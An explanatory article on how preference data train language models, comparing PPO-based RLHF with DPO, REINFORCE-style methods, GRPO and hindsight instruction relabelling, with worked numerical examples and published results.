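# Hindsight fine-tuning on language feedback and sequence likelihood calibration as alternatives to PPO

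## How preferences become a training signal

Pretraining on web documents teaches a large language model to predict which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. Without further training, the model may continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore train the model further, and one signal they use is human preference, which they collect by having people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one.

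Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) converts those marks into a numerical reward and then adjusts the model so that its answers receive higher rewards. Early work on language models usually made this adjustment with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which samples new answers from the model throughout training. In 2023 several groups proposed alternatives to PPO. Some trained the model on its own answers after attaching instructions or feedback in words, and others directly raised the probability of preferred answers. They kept most of RLHF's vocabulary and much of its mathematics. The field has since grown, and Lambert's textbook, which was still being revised in November 2026, describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

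### Demonstrations and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, and it produces an answer by sampling from that distribution.

Training on preferences usually starts from a policy that already answers questions. Developers create this policy by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect answers worth imitating and raise the probability that the policy assigns to them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on preferences, was fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations from hired labellers. But a policy that copies its examples perfectly is only as good as those examples, and good ones are expensive to write.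 People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

A *preference pair* records one such comparison as a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine answers at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, since two of their training labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A pair also doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of each preference as a margin in training, but according to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

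### The likelihood of a whole answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer, its *sequence likelihood*, is the product of these token probabilities. Since products of many small numbers become unmanageably tiny, practitioners add logarithms instead. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5:

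- likelihood: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2
- log-likelihood: −0.693 − 0.223 − 0.693 = −1.609

SFT maximises this sum for the demonstrated answers. A fourth token with probability 0.9 would lower the likelihood to 0.18, so length reduces an answer's likelihood regardless of its quality.

Length is only one reason why likelihood is a poor guide to quality. *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the training data, which typically hold a single target answer for each input. The model learns to tell plausible text from implausible, but it never sees two plausible answers compared. One symptom was already known from beam search, which looks for high-probability outputs by tracking several candidates at once. Beyond a certain number of candidates, tracking more of them produces worse text.

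A small example shows the same mismatch. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The *reference model*, which is the policy after SFT, gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A judge calls A good with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.9, so it calls the reference model's answer good 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9). The reference model ranks the answers in the reverse of the judge's order, so training has to move probability from A towards C.

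### From pairs to a score

The standard route from comparisons to a reward goes through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that a judge picks an answer in proportion to its share of the pair's combined strength. If the strength is written as $e^{r}$, the chance that the preferred answer wins depends only on the difference between two scores:

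$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. A *reward model* is a network, usually a language model with a new output layer, that reads a prompt and one answer and returns the score $r$. Developers fit it by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

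$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. With equal scores the model predicts a coin toss and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the predicted chance of winning is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13; if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. The penalty therefore falls mostly on pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

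Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change this loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers represented in the training data 72% of the time and those of held-out labellers 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another at a similar rate, so much of the remaining error may come from disagreement among people.

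Some developers instead train a *ranking model*, which takes both answers as input and predicts which is better. It can order a set of candidates, but it doesn't give each one an individual score.

### The objective and its optimum

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that maximising expected reward alone leads the policy to put all its probability on the single best-scoring answer. In the example, the model would always say C and the judge would approve 90% of the time, but the model would lose all its original variety. A more accurate reward would not help, since the objective itself causes the collapse. They concede that a single best output may be all that anyone wants for translation or summarisation, but argue that even there a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

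The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalized. The penalty preserves variety. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, which is the reason *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) lists first.

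This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \;\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The policy $\pi^{*}$ multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by the sum $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the penalty and combining both terms under one logarithm turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^{*}$.

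In the three-answer example, let the reward be the probability that the judge calls the answer good, and let $\beta$ be 0.5. The weights are 0.6 × e^0.4 = 0.895 for A, 0.3 × e^1 = 0.815 for B and 0.1 × e^1.8 = 0.605 for C. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.316, gives the fourth column of the table.

| Answer | Judge calls it good | Reference model | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
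| A | 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.387 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.352 | 0.052 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.261 | 0.943 |
| Good answers overall | | 36% | 49% | 88% |

With the higher penalty, A remains the most likely answer even though it is the worst. With the lower penalty, the policy puts nearly all its probability on C.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics through control theory in the 2000s, and finds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They treat choosing a target distribution and choosing a method for reaching it as separate problems, so the method need not be reinforcement learning.

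That argument concerns the exact optimum, which no one can compute for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $Z(x)$ for answers of 100 tokens is a sum over roughly 10^470 sequences. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same objective covers rewards from human preference and from automatic checks of correctness, but that PPO and its successor GRPO (which scores several answers to one prompt against each other) optimise only approximations to it. Because of such approximations, two methods with the same theoretical optimum can produce quite different models.

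### Direct Preference Optimization

The best-known way around PPO uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward. Let $\rho(y)$ be an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. If the policy is the optimal one, the answer's reward must equal $\beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the reward-model loss with the policy's own log-probability ratios in place of the scores:

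$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises this loss on a fixed set of pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the experiments of the paper that introduced it, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Methods like DPO that train the policy on preference pairs with a single loss are now called *direct alignment algorithms*.

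### Whose answers the model learns from

Any of these losses can use answers from two sources. *On-policy* answers are sampled from the current policy, so the data change as the policy changes. *Offline* data are a fixed set collected earlier, perhaps from other models. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolate this distinction by running the same loss with both kinds of answers and changing nothing else. Usage varies elsewhere. In their survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call a method "online" when it gathers samples during training, and "on-policy" only if those samples come from the policy it is optimising.

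The difference matters because the sampling policy's probabilities determine which answers are available to learn from. Eight samples from the reference model in the example will all miss C 43% of the time. A policy that has already moved towards C produces it far more often, and its fresh samples show its current mistakes. The drawback is that new answers must be judged as they appear. People are too slow for that, so a reward model usually takes their place, and Tang and colleagues stress that it learns from the same preference pairs that an offline method would use directly. Fresh sampling therefore adds no new human judgements, and it is not obvious in advance that it should help.

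Real projects often fall in between. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were of outputs from its supervised models, with some from later PPO versions. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reused people's preferences about summaries written by other models.

### Two meanings of calibration

SLiC stands for *sequence likelihood calibration*. Zhao and colleagues call a model's sequence likelihoods calibrated when better answers receive higher likelihood than worse ones. If C is the best answer and A the worst, a policy that gives C, B and A probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is calibrated in this sense.

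In most other work, "calibration" refers to confidence. A model is calibrated in that sense if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) measures miscalibration as the gap between accuracy and confidence. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 cannot be estimates of how likely each answer is to be good, because the likelihoods of rival answers must sum to one, while the judge's chances of approving them sum to 1.6.

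Training on preferences may make a model's confidence less well calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that SFT gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model well-calibrated confidence, and that reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. But the DPO result is weak evidence about ordinary preference training, because the rejected answer on two of the tasks was an empty string.

### The competing positions

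Defenders of reinforcement learning argue that optimising a scalar reward on fresh samples, with PPO or a similar algorithm, is worth the complexity. Advocates of hindsight methods reply that a single number leaves out most of what a judge could say. They attach instructions or written feedback to answers the model has already given, and train on the result with ordinary supervised learning. Supporters of SLiC-HF argue that the policy only needs to rank answers correctly, which a simple loss on sequence likelihoods can teach it. Work from 2025 and 2026 uses written feedback in online training, so that the model learns from criticism of answers it has just produced.

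## The case for reinforcement learning with PPO

The argument for reinforcement learning starts from the weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the SFT loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including the bad ones. During training the model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can leave it in a context unlike any it was trained on.

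Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, making each more or less likely according to its score, so the quality of the demonstrations does not limit how good the model can become. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes part of the gain over SFT to exploration, in which the reward model guides the policy towards good answers that the SFT data do not contain. A reward model can also score answers to prompts that no one has labelled, and Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO on 31,000 customer prompts without collecting human labels for them. Developers can also adjust the KL penalty to control how closely the policy stays to the reference model.

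### One step of PPO

PPO repeats a short cycle of sampling and updating. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), the policy writes 512 summaries in each cycle. The reward model scores each finished summary, and the training program credits the score to the last token. A summary that never reaches an end marker gets a fixed score of −1.

The program then applies the KL penalty to each token. It divides the policy's probability for the token by the reference model's, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by β, and subtracts the result from the token's reward. Most tokens therefore receive only a small negative or positive reward, and the last token also receives the score.

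A score at the end doesn't reveal which tokens earned it. PPO uses a second trainable network, the *value network* (or critic), to predict from a partial answer how much reward is still to come. The *advantage* of a token measures how much better things went after it than the value network had predicted. If $R_t$ is the reward at token $t$ after the penalty, and $V_t$ is the prediction just before that token, the usual estimate is

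$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

with the prediction after the last token set to zero. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate relies on the value network. At λ = 1 it compares the reward that actually followed with the prediction. At λ = 0 it compares each prediction only with the next reward and the next prediction. Here is an invented answer of three tokens with a score of 2 and β = 0.05:

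| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the reference model | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Reward after the penalty | −0.02 | 0.01 | 1.95 |
| Value network's prediction | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.18 | −0.29 | 1.05 |

The answer did better than predicted, so at λ = 1 every token gets credit. At λ = 0 the second token is blamed only because the value network's prediction fell after it. If that prediction was wrong, training makes a good token less likely.

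The last stage changes the policy. Let $f_t$ be the token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(f_t\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(f_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

which raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others, but only up to a limit. With ε = 0.2, a good token that had probability 0.30 stops gaining from the objective once it reaches 0.36, and a bad one stops losing at 0.24. The limit lets the program reuse a batch safely. Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch, during which the policy drifts away from the version that wrote the answers, and then they sample again. A full run covers a million summaries, or nearly 2,000 cycles.

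This procedure needs four models: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model. Training updates only the first two, but the other two must still run on every answer. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, the policy, value network and reward model were all the same size. They kept the value network separate from the policy so that its early updates could not damage the pretrained policy, and initialized it from the reward model.

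### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues ran the experiment that later methods are compared against. Writers on Reddit often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and held out about 5%. Paid labellers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries. The researchers then trained policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and asked labellers to choose between the policies' summaries and those by the original posters.

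Labellers preferred the small policy's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. PPO had trained the policies to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the larger policy's win rate by about 5 points, to about 65%. Without any training on news, the larger policy also summarized news articles well, with ratings nearly equal to those of a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

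In the same study, when labellers compared two summaries from PPO-trained policies, the supervised model's log-probabilities agreed with their choices no more than half the time, while the reward model agreed 62% of the time. Using a larger supervised model did not reliably improve agreement.

But the original posters' summaries are a modest standard. Labellers gave top marks for overall quality to 23% of them, compared with 45% of the larger policy's summaries. The comparison with supervised learning is also uneven, because the researchers spent thousands of labeller hours on preference data and couldn't afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations. The result is good evidence that preference data improve summaries, but it doesn't show that PPO is the best way to use the data. The alternatives of 2023 use such data without PPO.

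### From summaries to general requests

Two years later Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to the varied requests that customers sent to OpenAI. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These figures measure the combined effect of SFT and PPO, but labellers also preferred the PPO models to models trained with SFT alone.

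Training the largest model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 12 times the 4.9 used for SFT but less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. PPO also lowered scores on several public benchmarks. A stronger KL penalty reduced reward considerably and never fully restored those scores. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into PPO worked better, which suggests that staying close to the reference model is not enough to preserve everything the model could do before.

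ChatGPT made the approach famous, and Lambert recalls that many early projects built on PPO because people understood that OpenAI had used a variant of it.

### Complaints about PPO

The first practical objection to PPO is the memory its four models need. "SLiC-HF: Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback" makes memory central to its comparison of computational requirements. Constant sampling also adds to the compute needed. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. PPO also has many settings, and small errors in the code can ruin a run without any obvious failure. The value network adds noise, as the λ = 0 row of the table illustrates. Ouyang and colleagues found that 175-billion-parameter reward models could be unstable in training, which made them less suitable for initializing the value network,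 so they used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout.

Huang and colleagues gave evidence that outside researchers could make PPO work. They openly reproduced the Reddit experiment using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four random seeds for each size, and one learning rate for every stage. With GPT-3.5 as judge, their best model's summaries beat the original posters' nearly 80% of the time. Longer summaries won more often, which inflates that figure, but the PPO models still beat the SFT models at every length. The team also trained DPO models on the same comparisons. At all three sizes, DPO's implicit reward predicted human choices less accurately than a separate reward model did, which supports keeping the reward model.

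Their account also supports the critics, because they had to document more than 20 implementation details. For example, many programs use the same token to mark the end of an answer and to fill empty space in a batch. The model then never learns to stop, and the reward model's score, which is taken at the end marker, is not valid. Dropout, a routine training technique, has to be turned off because it corrupts the probability ratios. Even with these details right, two of the four runs at the smallest size failed. The reward kept rising while the policy produced sentences with no spaces between the words, and GPT-3.5 preferred those summaries less than 20% of the time. The reward models at that size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, so the fault may not lie with PPO. This kind of over-optimisation also affects PPO's rivals, and a later section compares them.

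### Removing the value network

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) accept most of the complaints but blame PPO rather than reinforcement learning. PPO's designers wanted to stabilise agents that start from random behaviour, whose updates can be large and erratic. After SFT, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. The value network reduces random variation between updates but introduces systematic error, and they argue that this is a bad trade when the variation is already small. In their tests, reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0. Clipping affected under 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off did no harm.

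They therefore return to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, and treat the whole answer as one action. The update follows

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the score minus the KL penalty, $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward so far, and $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the direction that most increases the answer's log-likelihood. SFT follows the same direction for a demonstration. REINFORCE is in effect SFT on the model's own answers, with a weight that turns negative when an answer scores below the baseline.

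Sampling several answers to the same prompt gives a better baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. Suppose four samples from the earlier example come out as A, B, B and C, with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, ignoring the penalty. The three answers other than C have an average reward of 0.4, so C gets a weight of +0.5. A gets −0.43 and each B gets −0.03. RLOO doesn't need a value network because it calculates the baseline from the other samples.

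Ahmadian and colleagues tested the methods on the Reddit data and on Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 as judge. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the model won against a reference answer:

| Method | Reddit, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
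| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The PPO row is somewhat suspect. On the dialogue data, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging 16.5 tokens, against 104 for DPO, which looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the algorithm. Huang and colleagues got a much higher rate from PPO on the Reddit data with the same base model, but they used a different judge, so the two numbers are hard to compare. DPO also beat plain REINFORCE on both dialogue tests, so the advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO there depends on drawing several samples per prompt. The authors did not use human judges or study over-optimisation.

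Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which announced a tool for training with RLOO, reports that RLOO uses 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO and trains two to three times as fast, with a competitive win rate.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also from 2024, makes the same substitution but keeps PPO's clipping. It subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For the four samples above, the average is 0.525 and the standard deviation is 0.249, so C gets an advantage of +1.51 and A gets −1.31. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. According to Lambert, GRPO differs from RLOO in practice mainly in its clipping and in how it applies the KL penalty.

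### What developers use now

GRPO and its variants have replaced PPO in several open training recipes. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code, switched between releases of its OLMo 2 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists PPO settings for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, then reports a switch to GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter model. According to the team, the switch also removed the need for a reward model. Automatic checkers already supplied the rewards under PPO, but a PPO value network often starts as a copy of a reward model.

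The successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), also uses DPO. Its reasoning models go through SFT, then DPO, then a modified form of GRPO. Further SFT on a stronger model's answers made the model worse, but training with DPO on those same answers, paired with much weaker ones, made it better. Reinforcement learning then improved the model more when it followed DPO than when it followed SFT directly.

In the reinforcement learning stage, rule-based checkers score mathematics and instruction-following, test cases score code, and a language model grades chat answers from 0 to 1. The team drops the division by the standard deviation because it gives too much weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They also drop the KL penalty, and report that this did not cause over-optimisation or instability. Lambert sees a trend toward dropping the penalty wherever rewards come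 from checkers. This removes one part of the original case for PPO, its adjustable limit on drift from the reference model, at least when the reward is hard to exploit.

The benefits of reinforcement learning depend on the task. On IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys constraints that a program can check, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 34.4 after DPO and 68.1 after the longest run of reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat answers, it scored 78.6 after DPO and 69.1 after the same run, no better than after SFT. Chat made up about a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts. This run therefore gives little evidence that reinforcement learning improves on a direct alignment algorithm for open-ended preferences.

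*Ministral 3* (2026), a report on small models from the French company Mistral, describes applying GRPO directly after SFT, in two stages. The first covers mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The second includes general chat. In this stage, a language model checks each answer against criteria written for the prompt, and the reward is the fraction of criteria the answer meets. Mistral found that this improved chat and instruction-following without lowering scores on the technical benchmarks. Two reports cannot establish what every laboratory does, but they show that an alternative to PPO now also has to compete with simpler kinds of reinforcement learning.

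These simpler methods resolve the complaints about the value network and much of the complaint about memory. They don't reduce the computation needed for sampling, which has grown with long chains of reasoning. The Olmo 3 reasoning models generated more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average during training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 computing nodes generated answers while 8 updated the policy, and those 8 spent three-quarters of their time waiting for data. Better engineering cut the run for the 7-billion-parameter model from about 15 days to 6, but generation was still the bottleneck. A later section takes up the experimental question of whether fresh answers are worth this much computation.

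## The case for relabelling instructions in hindsight

Reinforcement learning makes failed answers less likely, but sometimes it learns nothing from them. If every sample for a prompt scores zero, GRPO subtracts a group average of zero and the update is zero. Hindsight methods keep the failed answer and change the instruction, because the answer may satisfy a different one.

### Hindsight experience replay

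The idea comes from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) imagine a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. A standard algorithm would learn little from the miss, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. They use *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, in which the policy receives a goal along with the current situation, so one network can learn to reach many goals.

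The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" uses a row of bits. The policy flips one bit at a time until the row matches a random target, and it loses a point for every step before the match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained policy practically never hits the target and all its attempts look equally bad. The method stores each attempt twice, once with the original target and once with the row it ended on relabelled as the target, so the second copy always counts as a success. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits without these copies, but up to 50 with them. With the same method, a simulated robot arm learned to push, slide and lift objects almost perfectly, while the unmodified algorithm failed at all three tasks.

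Relabelling requires a way to work out which goal an attempt achieved, which is easy when the goal is the position of a box. It also requires a learning algorithm that can use attempts the policy made when given a different goal. In the published NIPS reviews of *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), one reviewer liked the idea but worried that it would seldom apply without a great deal of insight into the task. This is less of a worry for language models in one respect, because nearly any text satisfies some instruction, but finding that instruction is hard.

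### Hindsight Instruction Relabeling

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language models in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. In their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), the instruction is the goal, the question and the tokens written so far are the situation, and the next token is the action.

Training alternates between two phases. In the sampling phase, the model answers training questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". It samples from its unadjusted probabilities (temperature 1), so its answers vary. A script compares each answer with the known solution and, if the answer is wrong, changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". In the learning phase, the model trains on all the instruction-answer pairs with supervised learning. The method uses no reward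 model, value network or KL penalty.

Suppose a question lists a plum, a violin, a banana and a flute, and asks how many are fruits. The model answers "3". HIR stores the question and the "3" with a new instruction, to generate a wrong answer. Minimizing the supervised loss, $-\log \pi(o \mid p^*, q)$, then raises the probability of the output $o$ given the question $q$ and the new instruction $p^*$.

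By itself, this loss doesn't discourage the model from answering "3" when someone asks for a correct answer. HIR therefore adds a contrastive loss, which compares how likely each output is under its own instruction and question with how likely it is under the others in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_{i} \log \frac{\pi(o_i \mid p_i, q_i)}{\sum_{k} \pi(o_i \mid p_k, q_k)}$$

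Suppose the batch contains only one other example, which has the same question, the original instruction and the right answer, "2". The table uses invented numbers to show how the losses for the output "3" change with its probabilities.

| | Before training | "3" more likely under "wrong" | and less likely under "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "3" when asked for a wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
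| Probability of "3" when asked for a correct answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Supervised loss | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

Only the contrastive loss belongs to the last step, where the model learns something about answering correctly from the failure. Real batches contain 64 random examples, so most comparisons are with other questions.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}}$$

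with α = 1 and β = 0.001. The entropy term is the sum of the model's probabilities times their logarithms. It is lowest when the probabilities are spread evenly, so minimising it keeps the model from settling on one answer too early and having nothing new to sample.

HIR also relabels parts of outputs. It picks a random point in an output, moves everything before that point into the input, and trains the model to write the rest under an instruction that fits how the rest turned out. This *sub-output relabelling* corresponds to choosing later states of an attempt as goals, which worked best in Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments.

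### What the failures can add

The three-answer example from the opening section shows how much of this depends on the extra terms. The reference model usually gives A, the worst answer, and rarely C, the best, so the judge approves only 36% of its answers. If a model trains on a very large number of labelled samples until it matches them exactly, it gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25 when asked for a good answer, and the judge approves 50%. Sampling from this new policy and repeating the process raises approval to 64%.

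However, in the exact case, a developer could get the same result much more simply by discarding the rejected answers and imitating the rest, because the rejected answers only determine what the model does when someone asks for a bad answer. Any benefit from keeping them must come from the contrastive term, or from what the network learns about the task in general while fitting both labels. The same is true of other methods that condition on a verdict, though Chain of Hindsight and the feedback-conditional policy, which the next section covers, put much more than a verdict in the prompt.

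### The BigBench test

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether training on failures helps in practice by comparing HIR with Final-Answer RL (FARL), which used the same code but discarded wrong answers before training. They also compared it with PPO, which received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and with ordinary fine-tuning, which trained on the correct answers themselves. The other methods used those answers only to check the model's output. The experiments trained FLAN-T5-large, a Google model that could already follow instructions, on 12 reasoning tasks from the public test collection BigBench. Each task was treated separately, with 80% of its questions used for training and 20% for testing.

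The averages in the table come from the scores for individual tasks. In Tracking Shuffled Objects, the model must follow a series of swaps among five or seven players.

| Method | All 12 tasks | Tracking, five players | Tracking, seven players | Other ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.8 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 30.0 |
| PPO | 34.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 39.5 |
| FARL | 56.2 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 64.9 |
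| HIR | 67.7 | 61.2 | 42.6 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 73.9 |

HIR leads FARL by 11.5 points and PPO by 33. (Zhang, Liu and colleagues give the two gains in reverse order in their text.) More than half of the lead over FARL comes from the two tracking tasks. On the other ten tasks, the lead is only 6 points, and ordinary fine-tuning outscores HIR. The tracking results also look unstable. A smaller model trained with HIR scored 68.3 on the seven-player version, while the larger model scored 42.6. Without error bars, it is hard to know how much of HIR's advantage would appear again in a second run.

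The PPO result is weak evidence about PPO as a method. Most of its small gain over the untrained model comes from two tasks, Date Understanding and the three-object version of Logical Deduction. The researchers tuned the settings on one task and used them for all the others. The best learning rate was the lowest of the four they tried, so a lower one might have worked better. Their PPO settings also trained only two of the network's layers.

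HIR's feedback also came from a script that knew the right answer to every training question, rather than from human preferences, and most of the tasks were multiple choice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that HIR could use a reward model by relabelling an answer with an instruction to write one that ranks at about the 75th percentile of the training data, but they did not test this. The experiment therefore supports learning from failures on questions with checkable answers, but does not show whether it works for summaries or conversation, where PPO's advocates had made their case.

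Removing individual components shows that HIR is more delicate than ordinary supervised learning. Without the entropy term, accuracy fell from 90.3 to 47.2 on Geometric Shapes and from 91.7 to 48.3 on three-object Logical Deduction. Without label smoothing, which stops the model from becoming fully confident in its training targets, the Logical Deduction score fell to 23.3, below the untrained model's 33.3. HIR avoids PPO's extra networks but still needs exploration. The reported ablations do not include removing the contrastive term, the part of the loss that most directly uses failures to improve correct answers.

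### Replaying failures inside reinforcement learning

HIR's new instruction records only that the answer was wrong. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), from a different group, presents a method that writes more informative instructions. The method has a confusingly similar name, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), and it works inside reinforcement learning instead of replacing it.

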